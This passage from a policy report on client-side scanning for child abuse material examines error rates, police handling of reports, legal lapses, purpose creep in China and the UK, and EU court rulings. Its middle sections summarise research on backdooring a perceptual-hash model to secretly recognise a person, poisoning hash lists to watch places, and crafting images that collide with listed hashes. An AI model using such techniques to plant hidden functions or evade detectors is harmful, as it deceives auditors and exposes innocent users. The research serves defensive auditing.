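| Academic grooming detectors | 92% accuracy | Academic researchers | Mostly not |

### What the companies' error rates leave out

Meta reported far more cases to the Commission than the other companies, and its error ratio looks very low. It took action on 3.6 million items from EU users in 2023 and later restored about 11,600, or 0.32%. In 2024 the ratio was 0.12%.

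But Meta counts a mistake only if the user appeals and wins. Users appealed about 254,500 items in 2023, and Meta restored 4.6% of those. If Meta was wrong just as often about the items nobody appealed, the true error rate would also be 4.6%, or about 164,000 items. The true rate is probably lower, because people who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal. The evidence suggests a rate between 0.3% and 5%, provided that Meta decided the appeals correctly.

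LinkedIn reported a 0% error rate for both years, based on zero reversals out of zero appeals. Microsoft said it had too little data to give a rate. None of the companies reported separate error rates for each technology, which the European Commission needed to judge whether the tools were reliable enough.

Nearly all these figures come from scanning on companies' servers, and they apply only partly to phones. The arithmetic is the same, and a hash match should be about as accurate on a phone if it runs the same software. A classifier might do worse, because it has to be small enough to run on cheap phones. The base rate might also be lower if the software checks the whole gallery, since people keep many family photos that they never send. An offender who has the scanner on his own phone can also test altered pictures until one gets past it.

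Human review would change the most. Google's reviewers can look at a flagged picture because it is already on Google's servers. On an encrypted service, the phone would first have to send the picture out for review. Even if reviewers then discarded the flag as false, the phone would have revealed a private picture that no company previously had.

### Reports that lead to no offender

Police receive many more useless reports than Google's figures suggest. Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, according to a joint press release with the interior ministry and the commissioner for child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024*, 2025). Of these, 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law, and about 99,000 were not. A Bundestag (2025) paper gives 89,336 relevant reports for 2023, about half of that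 year's total. The relevant share rose to around 60% in the first five months of 2026, according to the government's answer to the Bundestag (2026).

The remaining reports are false alarms for the German police, but the scanner may not have made a mistake. A company may be right under American law to report a picture that is legal in Germany. The totals also include reports that began with a user's complaint or a public post. They therefore show how much lawful content reaches the police, but not how often the software misjudged it. Opponents often treat these reports as scanner errors. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, calls them false reports, and so does Donata Vogtschmidt, the Left Party MP who asked the government for the figures.

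A scan can correctly detect illegal content and still implicate an innocent person. In 2024, ZAC NRW declined to open around 2,300 investigations after concluding that the people reported to it had done nothing wrong, because someone had hijacked their social media accounts and posted abuse material from them. A prosecutor still had to read every case before dropping it. ZAC NRW has 13 prosecutors doing this work, and they completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025, an average of more than 1,100 each.

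| Why a report leads to no offender | Example | Would a more accurate detector help? |
|---|---|---|
| The software misjudges the picture or text | A classifier flags flowers | Yes |
| The content is lawful in the user's country | Some of the reports that the BKA sets aside | Only if it could apply each country's law |
| Somebody else used the account | The 2,300 cases in North Rhine-Westphalia | No |
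| Police cannot find out who used the account | The internet provider has deleted its records | No |

Leads often fail to identify a suspect. The BKA's president, Holger Münch, said that 75% of leads currently identify one and that this could rise to 95% if providers had to keep internet addresses for three months, according to heise's *Sexual abuse*. But that would be another way of collecting data about everybody, so it would not satisfy opponents of suspicionless surveillance.

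Some suspects are children. The government told the Bundestag that the BKA does not know how many, because state police determine a suspect's age only after the BKA has passed on the report. A correct flag may therefore concern an abuser or a 14-year-old who forwarded a classmate's picture, and the federal totals do not distinguish between them.

### A father in San Francisco

A few wrongly accused people have told their stories. The best known is a San Francisco father, identified only as Mark, whom Kashmir Hill wrote about in *The New York Times* in August 2022. In February 2021 his toddler's genitals were swollen, and a nurse asked the parents to send photos before a video consultation. Mark took them with his Android phone, which automatically copied them to Google's cloud. The doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics.

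Two days after he took the photos, Google disabled Mark's account. He lost his email, contacts and family photos, and also his phone number, because Google was his mobile carrier. He appealed and explained what had happened, but Google rejected the appeal. Google had also reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained warrants for his search and location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred and tried to contact Mark, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. Google still refused to restore the account.

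Google's software had found a real picture of a naked child, but neither the software nor the reviewers identified why it was taken. If a reviewer confirms such a flag, Google counts it as correct in its error ratio. The low ratios therefore exclude the mistakes that reviewers also make, which have the worst consequences.

Mark's photos were in a cloud backup, not an encrypted message, but a classifier on the phone would have to classify the same images. Matching against a list of known images almost certainly would not have flagged them, because the photos were new.

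### Children found and offenders convicted

But police might never have found some children without a report. The European Commission concludes that voluntary scanning seems to do a good deal to protect many children, including some who are still being abused. Its data support the view that scanning helps but give little idea of how much.

The evaluation's table of identified children adds up to 22,473 for 2024, of whom Germany reported 19,344. Germany's figure covers all minors whom its police recorded as victims of sexual abuse that year, as The Standard's *AI playing a growing role in child sexual abuse German report warns* (2026) shows, including children abused at home whose cases had nothing to do with the internet. Without Germany, the total is 3,129. Some other countries also included cases that did not begin with a company's report, and several gave partial figures or none.

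The Commission could not calculate how many children the scanning had helped to identify, but a few countries link their results to reports more directly. The table covers 2022 to 2024, and Estonia's number of reports comes from NCMEC.

| Country | Reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 44,288 | 25 children identified |
| Denmark | 28,412 | 6,849 cases opened |
| Estonia | 15,286 | 18 convictions |
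| Sweden | 63,226 | 232 convictions |

In Austria, police identified one child for about every 1,770 reports. That may still be well worth the effort if that one report ends years of abuse. The ratio also leaves out children identified by police in other countries, and offenders whom police stopped without identifying a victim. But the number of reports keeps growing, and it reached 21,830 in 2025, the government told the Austrian Parliament.

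Sweden's results are more encouraging. Police there identified three children in 2022, 28 in 2023 and 118 in 2024, not counting cases that never became police reports. In 2023 they ran a national operation to work through reports they had set aside, some from 2018. Police may therefore have left useful leads untouched for years because they didn't have time to follow them up.

Convictions are harder to compare because cases take years and several reports often concern the same person. Sweden listed 123 convictions for 2022 and 14 for 2024, but it counts only final judgments, so more may follow. Only Sweden and Estonia confirmed that all the convictions they listed resulted from NCMEC reports.

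In the early 2020s, Britain's National Crime Agency said that police work against online child abuse led to about 800 arrests and safeguarded about 1,200 children each month. Company reports contributed to many of these cases, but the figures also include undercover work and other investigations. The children counted as "safeguarded" can include a suspect's own children, whether or not he had abused them.

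Mertens, a conservative German member of the European Parliament, makes a stronger claim in *Übergangsregelung zu Darstellungen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauchs*, saying that around eight in ten investigations into child sexual abuse begin with reports from online platforms. The German figures do not obviously support this. According to heise, the BKA forwarded cases based on NCMEC reports to the state authorities 16,000 times in 2024. Police recorded 16,354 cases of child sexual abuse that year and more than 52,000 involving illegal images of minors, according to *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum* (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026). If each forwarded case led to one recorded case, NCMEC reports would account for less than a quarter of the total. The true share may be higher, because one report can lead police to a whole group.

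In September, Rupp and other Bundestag members from the far-right AfD asked the government how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions. Germany told the Commission that it could not supply its own statistics on voluntary scanning because it had no legal basis for such scanning.

### What happened when the law lapsed

Scanning in the EU has twice lost its legal basis, which should have let researchers see what happens without scanning. The first time was in December 2020. Facebook, which sent far more reports than any other company, stopped searching private messages in the EU, while Google, Microsoft and some others continued. NCMEC counted 58% fewer reports concerning the EU in the first 18 weeks. The temporary regulation restored the legal basis in August 2021.

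The fall does not show up in Germany's annual figures. NCMEC reports rose 41%, from 55,635 in 2020 to 78,601 in 2021, according to a BKA infographic. An annual total can hide a drop that lasts several months, especially when reports are rising quickly. The totals also include reports about public posts and stored files, which the lapse did not affect.

Before the second lapse, on 3 April 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation and its co-signatories expected reports to fall as they had in 2021, and the BKA warned of a drastic decline. Dirk Peglow, chairman of the detectives' union BDK, said investigators must not lose a working source of leads without a replacement, but he also wanted a solution that kept communications confidential.

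The expected decline had not come by late June, when the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day. The numbers had fallen slightly, but the BKA said they often vary considerably and it could not establish a concrete connection with the lapse. It received an average of about 18,200 reports a month from January to May, compared with 17,100 in 2024, although the first three of those months came before the lapse.

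Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning, relying on other laws or their terms of service. Meister concludes that the EU law was unnecessary, but the episode shows only that the largest companies did not need the exception to continue for a few months. It does not show what would have happened if they had stopped, or whether a court would have accepted their reasons. The EU restored the exception on 23 July, according to CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026).

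The first lapse is better evidence of how many reports depend on scanning, because a large company actually stopped scanning. But the 58% figure measures a fall in reports, and many reports produce no result, so it doesn't show how many children police failed to find in those months.

### Counting reports is not counting protected children

The number of reports can change for reasons unrelated to the amount of abuse. NCMEC sent 109,434 reports concerning Hungary in 2022 and 25,643 in 2023, but abuse there surely did not fall by 77%. Reports of grooming across the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024. Some of that rise may reflect more abuse, but in 2024 the United States also began to require companies to report grooming.

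Police and NCMEC disagree on how many reports there are. NCMEC says it sent 235,310 reports concerning Poland in 2022, while the Polish authorities gave the Commission a figure of 145, so they were evidently counting different things.

More reports don't always lead to more investigations. Danish police received 44% more reports in 2024 than in 2022 but opened 15% fewer cases. The extra reports may have been weaker, or the police may not have had time to deal with them. Either way, doubling the number of reports might do little for children unless police also had more investigators.

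Supporters of scanning on phones often point to the recent fall in reports from messaging services. Reports concerning the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes the overall decline partly to end-to-end encryption, and the European Commission agrees that less reporting from messaging services explains much of it. This is good evidence that encryption reduces the number of reports. However, part of the decline is a change in counting, because NCMEC also began letting companies combine reports about a single viral incident. Some of the lost reports would also have concerned lawful pictures or people the police already knew about.

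A useful study would trace every NCMEC report a country received in one year through police and court files for at least three more years. For each report, researchers would record whether the content was illegal, whether police found a suspect or a child, whether they already knew about either, and whether abuse was still going on. They would also record accounts that companies wrongly closed and searches of innocent people's homes. A small random sample would not be enough, because at Austria's 2024 rate of six identified children from 18,276 reports, a sample of 2,000 would probably contain none.

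Such a study would show what reports lead to, but not what would have happened without them. To learn that, researchers need a comparison. Meta began making end-to-end encryption the default in Messenger in December 2023 and introduced it gradually. If countries received it at different times, researchers could compare how many children police identified in each country before and after the change, and how long that took. If companies ever introduce scanning on phones, they could start in randomly chosen regions so that researchers could make the same comparison.

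The number of investigators would have to stay the same in both groups, or the study would measure the effect of police budgets as well as scanning. The study should also include a third group of regions that receives no scanner but spends the same amount on undercover officers, hotlines and help for children. Otherwise scanning might look effective only because it was compared with doing nothing.

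## Can a scanner be held to its stated purpose?

Even an accurate scanner can serve a purpose its users never agreed to. This could happen in four main ways. Somebody could add entries to the list of illegal images. The supplier of the detection model could retrain or replace it. A new law could make phones report what they previously showed only to the user. And an outsider with no control over the scanner could plant material on somebody's phone to get that person flagged.

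### A copy detector that also recognised a face

*Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (Jain, Creţu and colleagues, 2023) tests a claim often made by supporters of list matching, that a perceptual hash can only find copies of known pictures. In its scenario, an agency supplies the hashing model to messaging companies, perhaps under a legal mandate, and secretly wants to find a particular person.

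Researchers trained ten ordinary models to recognise copies of pictures, including edited ones. They then trained ten more models to do the same task and also to recognise one person each from 100 photos. On new photos of these people, the models with the extra training typically flagged 67.2%, and the ordinary models flagged 1.2%.

The altered models did their official job almost as well as the ordinary ones. They found 49.3% of the copies, compared with 49.5%, and about 90% of the matches were right in both groups. A company that tested only how well the model finds copies would not notice the hidden feature. The feature also needs an entry on the list, but one per person was enough. Using dog photos in place of illegal images, the researchers showed that an attacker could disguise this entry so that anyone checking it would see a picture that seemed to belong there.

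Jain and colleagues also looked for signs that might alert an auditor. The altered models did not recognise faces in general, since they matched new photos of other people only 0.5% of the time. The activity inside the network looked much the same whether or not a picture contained a face. An auditor who tested photos of the target would easily discover the feature, but no auditor can test a model on everyone a government might want to find.

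The experiment's high error rate made the hidden feature unusually hard to notice. With a list of a million pictures, both the ordinary and the altered models wrongly flagged about 2,800 of every million innocent pictures, while Apple assumed one per million for its 2021 scanner. On photos of other people's faces, the altered models made about 83 false matches per million with the target, and the ordinary models made about six. That difference might attract attention in a much more accurate scanner. Stricter matching did not remove the feature. At the strictest setting tested, the altered models still flagged 65.5% of the target's photos, but they found only about a third of the copies they were supposed to find.

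Apple's threshold of 30 matches would have limited the damage. At a rate of 67.2%, an account would need about 45 photos of the target to reach it. Tourists who happened to photograph the target would stay well below that number, but the target's own phone, or a partner's, could easily have more. Apple's reviewers would then have seen harmless portraits. To learn anything, the agency would need a cooperative reviewer or a law requiring that it receive every flagged picture.

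### Watching a place through other people's photos

Hiding a feature in the model is risky for the attacker, because researchers can extract the model from a phone and the next update may destroy the feature. In *Experimental Analyses of the Physical Surveillance Risks in Client-Side Content Scanning*, Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2024) consider the list a better hiding place because it is confidential and its maintainers rarely remove anything. They tested whether a government could use the list to watch a place, such as a room where a journalist meets sources, by getting the scanner to flag photos taken there.

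The researchers built a stand-in list of 500,000 ordinary pictures and added 1,000 entries designed to match photos of one place. They did this for four tourist sights, using pictures from Instagram, and for two rooms they filmed themselves. They tried two kinds of perceptual hash, one based on a neural network and the other, Meta's PDQ, on a fixed formula. The table shows the share of new photos of each place that the scanner flagged.

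| Place | Neural-network hash | PDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Second room | 77.3% | 42.4% |
| First room | 44.5% | 18.3% |
| Leaning Tower of Pisa | 29.9% | 12.8% |
| Stonehenge | 24.7% | 25.8% |
| Pyramids of Giza | 20.9% | 23.8% |
| Lennon Wall, Prague | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Average | 36.2% | 23.7% |

This gives the attacker a much poorer view than a hidden camera would. The attacker sees nothing until somebody takes a photo, and the results were worse when the researchers moved the furniture or changed the lighting. With the neural-network hash, the scanner stopped flagging photos once a person filled more than about a third of the picture. The attacker would also have to get 1,000 disguised pictures past the people who check the list, or force them to add the entries. But these would make up only 0.02% of a real list of five million.

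Hooda and colleagues describe the effect on other people's photos as minimal. With the neural-network hash, the share of unrelated scenes that the scanner wrongly flagged rose from 0.41% to 0.47%. On a service that carries a billion such pictures a day, that would be about 600,000 extra flags daily, and a company that tracked its flags carefully might investigate the increase.

Their most useful finding for designers is that a scanner that tolerates bigger differences between two pictures catches more altered copies of illegal images but also makes it easier to watch a place. Settings strict enough to prevent this surveillance reduced detection of moderately altered images from about 40% to 2% with the neural-network hash, and from about 30% to 15% with PDQ. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, Labunets and colleagues, 2022), an earlier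 version of the study, reports a similar trade-off with Apple's NeuralHash. But Apple intended to accept only exact matches between hashes, while the researchers also accepted near matches, so Apple's planned scanner would probably have been harder to misuse in this way.

### Innocent pictures that match, and illegal ones that somebody planted

A government or a private enemy could also change the pictures that people receive, rather than the scanner. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), using a copy of NeuralHash taken from a Mac. They tried to alter 10,000 innocent pictures to match a stand-in list of 20,580 dog photos and succeeded with 90.8% of them. Most of the changes were hard to see. They also showed that people can alter a listed picture so that the scanner misses it.

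Struppek and colleagues describe two ways to misuse pictures altered to match entries on a scanner's list of known abuse images. Somebody could send them to an innocent person to get that person flagged. Or a government could circulate altered protest photos on social media and use the scanner to find out who had saved them. Inspecting the list would not expose the government's scheme, because the entry that matches the protest photo belongs to a genuine abuse image.

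Struppek and colleagues did not test Apple's threshold, second hash or human reviewers, which would have been good defences against the first danger. Human review protects much less against the second, because a government that controls or pressures the reviewers already has the list of accounts it wanted.

Planted pictures of real abuse would pass all these checks, and the 2,300 hijacked accounts in North Rhine-Westphalia show that criminals already get innocent people reported this way. A scanner that checks a whole photo library is especially vulnerable to planting, because WhatsApp on iPhones can automatically save received pictures to that library. A scanner that checks only what people send is safer, since the victim would have to pass the picture on, but that doesn't help if somebody else takes over the account.

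The victim could at least have better evidence. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) extends message franking, which lets a recipient prove what somebody sent, to whole conversations. The extended method proves the order in which messages were sent and received, and shows where the person reporting them has left some out. Its intended purpose is reporting abuse, but somebody accused of possessing a planted picture could use it to show which account sent the picture and that nobody had asked for it in the conversation. It cannot show what the two people may have arranged elsewhere.

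### Who certifies the list?

The simplest way to let outsiders check a scanner's list of forbidden pictures would be to publish it, but the pictures are illegal, and NCMEC gives companies even the hashes only in confidence, as Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) explains. Publishing the hashes would be risky because researchers have shown that attackers can partly reconstruct pictures from them. Users would therefore have had to trust that nobody had pressured NCMEC or Apple into adding other hashes. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) identifies that possibility as the main worry about Apple's plan.

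Outsiders also cannot rely on a single check of the list. Abelson and colleagues note that curators update it periodically, at a pace that depends partly on how offenders react. Every update is another chance to add something improper.

Apple's rule that every hash must come from two bodies under different governments protects against pressure from one government only if the two bodies examine the pictures separately. The IWF and NCMEC already exchange entries, which is sensible for finding abuse images. If one accepted the other's entries without examining the pictures, the second approval would add no protection.

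Two honest and independent bodies could still approve a disguised entry. Hooda and colleagues point out that the attacker would only need to submit the picture to both. Each would add it because it looked like an illegal image. Certification by several bodies therefore protects well against coercion but much less well against deception.

### Letting the public check

In 2021, two computer scientists at Princeton University, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, designed a system for finding harmful pictures on encrypted services, before Apple announced its own. Their paper, *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*, examined whether a service could match pictures without seeing the innocent ones. That August they wrote in the *Washington Post* that their own system was dangerous, because a government could easily have it search for other content.

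With Sarah Scheffler, they then proposed three cryptographic checks to make such misuse visible, in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023). The checks would work with existing designs and keep the list secret.

1. **Outside groups approve the list.** Child-protection groups examine the entries and certify the list. The company scrambles it for use on phones and proves that the scrambled version is the one the groups approved. Users no longer have to take the company's word for it.
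2. **The company proves that a lawful picture is not on the list.** A press-freedom group could, for example, ask about a famous protest photo. The company would answer with a proof that anyone can check and that does not disclose the rest of the list.
3. **Users eventually learn of false matches.** If the scanner wrongly matches somebody's picture, that person finds out, though not immediately.

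Apple's design shows how a company can prove that a lawful picture, such as a protest photo, is not on its list. Each listed hash x appears on the phone as xᵃ, where a is a number that only the company knows. If the protest photo has the hash z, the company publishes zᵃ and uses a standard technique to prove, without revealing a, that it used the same number. Anyone can then search the scrambled list for zᵃ, and if it is missing, the photo is not on the list.

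The proof covers only pictures that someone suspects are on the list and asks about, and a differently cropped version may have a different hash. Nobody can ask about a photo that does not exist yet, so the method would not reliably reveal entries meant to match future pictures of a room or a face. Notifying users of false matches could help, because people would learn that the scanner had flagged their holiday photos. But if the people misusing the scanner also decide which matches count as false, they have an obvious reason not to disclose them.

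| Safeguard | New entries in the list | Altered model | Planted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several bodies certify the list | Stops a single coerced body, but not disguised entries | No help | No help |
| Proof that a lawful picture is not listed | Works for pictures somebody asks about | No help | May expose altered innocent pictures, but not real abuse images |
| Later notice of false matches | May reveal misuse afterwards | May reveal misuse afterwards | Informs victims of altered innocent pictures |
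| Public log of model versions | No help | Shows that the model changed, but not what it learned | No help |
| Threshold and human review | Works if the reviewers are independent | Works if the reviewers are independent | Stops most altered innocent pictures, but not real abuse images |

None of these safeguards prevents a new law from changing what the scanner does. Scheffler and colleagues themselves say that technology alone cannot fully settle whether to trust the list or the software that uses it.

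The altered model is the hardest of the three technical problems. A public log like WhatsApp's can prove that everybody has the same model, but the models in Jain and colleagues' experiment would have passed that test. Outsiders would learn more if the developer published the training data and exact procedure, so that they could repeat the training and compare the results. This should be feasible for a model that only finds copies, because Jain and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary photos. It is much harder for a classifier that must learn what abuse looks like, because its developers cannot share the illegal pictures they used.

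For known images, a company can avoid the problem by using a fixed formula such as PDQ, which isn't trained and so can't have a face hidden in its training. The company would still have to protect the list, as the six places showed. The lack of training is a good reason to treat a scanner for known images differently from one that uses a trained classifier, even if both serve the same purpose at first.

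### When the law changes

A government can openly change a scanner's purpose by ordering the company to write a new version. The certificates and public logs will then show that everyone received it. Cryptography can ensure that the public finds out, which is valuable, but only if the law does not also require secrecy.

British law can require a company to give the government access to users' data. In early 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that the Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups. Apple stopped offering optional end-to-end encryption for backups to new UK users instead of building the access reportedly demanded. A company can resist such an order, but it may have to withdraw a security feature from its customers. Obeying would be easier for a company that had already installed a scanner.

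Police have also shown interest in using child-protection scanning for other crimes. In 2023, Balkan Insight reported on the minutes of a 2022 meeting between the European Commission and Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol had suggested that "other crime areas" would benefit from detection. The Commission's representative understood the wish but urged realism, given how sensitive the proposed scanning law already was. Europol, which would have received the results, thus wanted a wider search before the law existed, although political resistance can restrain such wishes.

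A law with broad definitions can come to cover new things without being amended. In *From Chat Control to Robot Control*, Akalin and Giaretta (2026) argue that the EU proposal could cover some robots, because it applies to publicly available services through which people communicate. One of their examples is a small robot that lets a sick child follow lessons and talk to classmates from home. The definition excludes services where communication is only a minor extra, but communication is this robot's main purpose. Their argument is about the proposal's wording, and nobody has proposed scanning children's conversations through robots.

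Their argument about risk is more convincing. The proposal makes companies assess the risk of abuse that remains after they take countermeasures. Since some risk always remains, an authority could use each assessment to ask for more countermeasures. Lawmakers could reduce this pressure by stating which measures are sufficient and which a company never has to take.

### Phone searches in Xinjiang

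Authorities in the Chinese region of Xinjiang have already used a secret file list to search a whole city's phones. They have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims since 2017. Residents had to install an app called Jingwang Weishi, and police also checked phones at checkpoints. The app computed a code for each file and compared it with a list of codes for forbidden files. According to a 2018 analysis for the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports internet freedom, the app sent information about the phone and its files to a server without encryption.

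In *China: Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights*, Human Rights Watch (2023) analysed a leaked police list of about 50,000 files that the authorities classed as "violent and terrorist". Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, police searched 1.2 million phones in the regional capital, Urumqi, almost 11 million times. They found matches on about 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 860.

The organisation then examined the files that had matched, about a thousand different ones. About 57% appeared to be ordinary religious material, including readings from the Quran. Only about 9% contained violence, and another 4% called for it. The official description of the list was therefore badly misleading, and nobody could have known this from the codes alone.

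The Chinese scanner was technically very close to the list-based scanners that companies have proposed for child sexual abuse material. In both, software on the phone computes a code for each file, checks it against a list the phone's owner cannot read, and reports any match to someone else. The Chinese version was cruder because it used ordinary hashes, which find only exact copies, and had no equivalent of Apple's match threshold.

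In Xinjiang the police compiled the list, ran the search and questioned the people it flagged, and no independent court or newspaper could stop them, whereas the proposals in Europe and the United States give these jobs to different organisations. Xinjiang is poor evidence that a narrow scanner tends to become a broad one, because the Chinese authorities wanted a broad search from the start. But it does show how much harm a simple file list can do when the same authority controls every step.

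### Fraud warnings in China and screenshots in North Korea

China's anti-fraud app is closer to an example of a scanner changing purpose. The Ministry of Public Security launched it in 2021 to warn people about suspicious calls, messages and websites, much as Google's and Meta's features do. By September 2021 it was on more than 200 million phones, and local officials had pressured some people to install it. The *Financial Times* then reported that police were using it to identify and question people who had visited foreign financial news sites. One user in Shanghai said officers had asked whether he had contacts abroad.

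The police could plausibly say that fraud often happens on foreign investment sites, so they may not have considered this a new purpose. An aim as vague as preventing fraud makes that argument easy. The important difference from the Western features is that the police run the app and learn what it detects.

North Korean devices can record what their owners do without sending anything. In 2016 the German researchers Florian Grunow, Niklaus Schiess and Manuel Lubetzki examined a North Korean tablet that took a screenshot whenever the user opened an app. Users could look at the screenshots but not delete them. In 2025 the BBC reported that a phone smuggled out of the country took a screenshot every five minutes and stored it in a folder the user could not open. Officials can presumably see the screenshots when they inspect the phone.

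The promise that nothing leaves the phone protects people only if nobody can force them to hand over the phone, or if the software keeps no record. WhatsApp's optional log of flagged messages helps users check the model, but a police officer or violent partner who gets hold of the unlocked phone could use the log too.

The North Korean tablet also refused to open files unless the government or the device itself had signed them. Like the British plan to block nude images, this restriction covers the whole device and the owner cannot remove it. The British filter would block one kind of picture on the phones of people who had not proved they were adults, while the North Korean one blocks almost everything from abroad. Both need an operating system controlled by someone other than the device's owner.

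### Has scanning spread elsewhere?

Democracies have also extended systems of this kind, sometimes openly. In 2004 the British telecoms company BT introduced Cleanfeed, a filter that blocked its customers from web pages on the IWF's list of child sexual abuse material. In 2011 film studios asked the High Court to make BT use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site for finding pirated films, and the court agreed. Judges later ordered internet providers to block other piracy sites and, in 2014, sites selling counterfeit luxury goods.

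This is a clear case of purpose expansion, and it was easy because Cleanfeed already existed. But each extension followed a public hearing under a law that Parliament had passed, and the filter did not report anyone. People can reasonably consider it an acceptable use of existing technology. The expansion still undermines the claim that a tool for fighting child abuse will stay limited to that purpose because everyone recognises how exceptional the crime is.

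Companies themselves have extended list matching to new kinds of material. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube, which already used hashes to find child sexual abuse material, announced a shared hash database for terrorist images and videos. Other services now match intimate pictures that adults have reported to stop former partners from spreading them, an expansion few victims would object to.

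In the most worrying American case, Yahoo reportedly searched all its users' incoming email in secret on behalf of US intelligence in 2015. Reuters reported the search in October 2016. *The New York Times* then reported, citing officials, that Yahoo had complied with a secret court order by adapting its existing filter for spam, malware and child sexual abuse material to look for a digital signature connected with a state-sponsored terrorist group. Yahoo called the Reuters article misleading. If the officials were right, the government needed only a new entry in a system that already examined every message. Opponents of scanning on phones expect the same to happen there.

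Spam filters are also the best example of scanners keeping to their stated purpose. Email companies have used them to scan billions of messages a day for more than twenty years, and nearly all of these filters still do what users expect. Virus scanners have even deeper access, since they can read every file on a computer and often send suspicious ones to the manufacturer. Misuse seems to be rare here too, but in 2017 American newspapers reported that Russian intelligence had used software from the Moscow company Kaspersky to find secret US files on a contractor's home computer. Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy.

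These filters have probably stayed close to their purpose because they mainly serve the person whose data they examine. The user wants them to work and can often switch to another product, and their results normally do not identify suspects to the police. Scam warnings have the same advantages, as long as only the phone's owner receives them. A scanner that reports abuse images has few of these advantages, because its results already go to the authorities and offenders must not be able to turn it off.

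Nobody can calculate from such cases how likely purpose expansion is, because newspapers ignore the thousands of filters that nobody misused, and the most serious misuse may remain secret. The cases do refute both the claim that expansion is inevitable and the claim that it is merely hypothetical.

Pandemic contact-tracing apps allow a more controlled comparison, because several governments introduced them for the same narrow purpose at about the same time. Singapore's ministers said that data from the TraceTogether app would be used only to trace infections. In January 2021 the government admitted that the police could also demand the data and had already used it in a murder investigation. After public anger, Parliament limited police access to seven categories of serious crime, which was stricter than the existing law but much broader than the original promise.

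Germany had two widely used Covid contact-tracing apps. Luca stored visitors' contact details centrally in encrypted form, and the law prohibited the police from using them. In late 2021, police in Mainz who were investigating a death obtained the details of people who had visited a restaurant, with the help of the local health office. Prosecutors later admitted that this had no legal basis. The official Corona-Warn-App kept its record of encounters on each phone under changing random codes, so there was no central list of names for the police to request.

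## What courts and constitutions allow

Singapore's Parliament could change the rules for its tracing app with an ordinary law. In Europe and the United States, constitutional rights limit what a law can do. No top court in either place appears to have ruled on a law requiring searches of everybody's private messages, so lawyers argue from rulings about similar measures. Those rulings suggest that the EU could not require such searches, and that evidence from them might be unusable in American courts. Britain has given its regulator the power to require such searches, but the regulator cannot use that power yet.

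### Proportionality and the essence of a right

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private communications and personal data. A law may limit these rights only if it defines the limits clearly, leaves the "essence" of the rights intact and is proportionate. A measure is proportionate only if it helps to achieve a legitimate aim, no milder measure would be enough, and the harm does not outweigh the benefit. A more important aim can therefore justify a more serious intrusion.

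The essence of a right is its core, which no aim can justify violating. A law that let the police open a suspect's letters would limit the right to private correspondence, but one that let them open everyone's letters would leave almost nothing of that right. A court could reject the second law without considering how many crimes it had helped the police solve.

The Court of Justice of the EU has developed these tests mainly in cases about metadata. The most relevant rulings are *Digital Rights Ireland*, *Schrems*, *La Quadrature du Net* and *SpaceNet*.

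| Ruling | Measure | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland*, 2014 | Companies store everyone's metadata for up to two years | Disproportionate, but the essence was intact because the law did not cover content |
| *Schrems*, 2015 | Authorities have general access to the content of communications | Violates the essence |
| *La Quadrature du Net*, 2020 | Companies automatically analyse everyone's traffic and location data | Lawful only for a limited time, against a serious threat to national security |
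| *SpaceNet*, 2022 | Companies store everyone's traffic and location data to help fight crime | Unlawful, but they may store data on particular groups or places |

The Court recognises that governments have a duty to protect children and calls child sexual abuse an extremely serious crime. But it does not treat even the most serious crime as a threat to national security. A government may therefore temporarily analyse everybody's metadata to prevent terrorist attacks, but not to find child abusers.

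The Court relaxed its approach somewhat in April 2024, when it let France store internet addresses to identify people who share pirated films and music. It required that the storage not allow anyone to draw precise conclusions about a person's private life. The ruling helps supporters of scanning only a little, because messages reveal far more than internet addresses.

### The Council's lawyers against the Commission

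The EU's data-protection authorities criticised the Commission's May 2022 proposal in a joint opinion that July. They feared that its vague conditions could lead to general scanning of almost all electronic communications, and they wanted grooming detection removed from it. They also warned that scanning on phones could give outsiders broad access to unencrypted content.

The most detailed official criticism is the Council of the European Union's *Opinion of the Legal Service* (2023), which the governments' own lawyers wrote that April. They compared a detection order with the French system in *La Quadrature du Net*. In both, companies automatically screen communications, including those of people with no link to a crime, for signs that the authorities have specified. They considered a detection order more intrusive because it covers what people write, not just whom they contact.

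The Commission had argued that an order would apply only to a service with a significant risk of abuse. The lawyers replied that this connects the crime to the service but not to the people who use it. They also expected offenders to move to other services, so the authorities would have to extend the orders until they covered nearly everything. The lawyers thought that any way of searching encrypted messages, including scanning on the phone, would make the intrusion worse.

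The lawyers concluded that the orders carried a serious risk of violating the essence of the right to privacy, and would probably be disproportionate even if they did not. The proposal was also too vague. It did not, for example, define an acceptable error rate. The lawyers recommended limiting orders to people with at least an indirect connection to abuse, and the Parliament adopted a similar limit that November.

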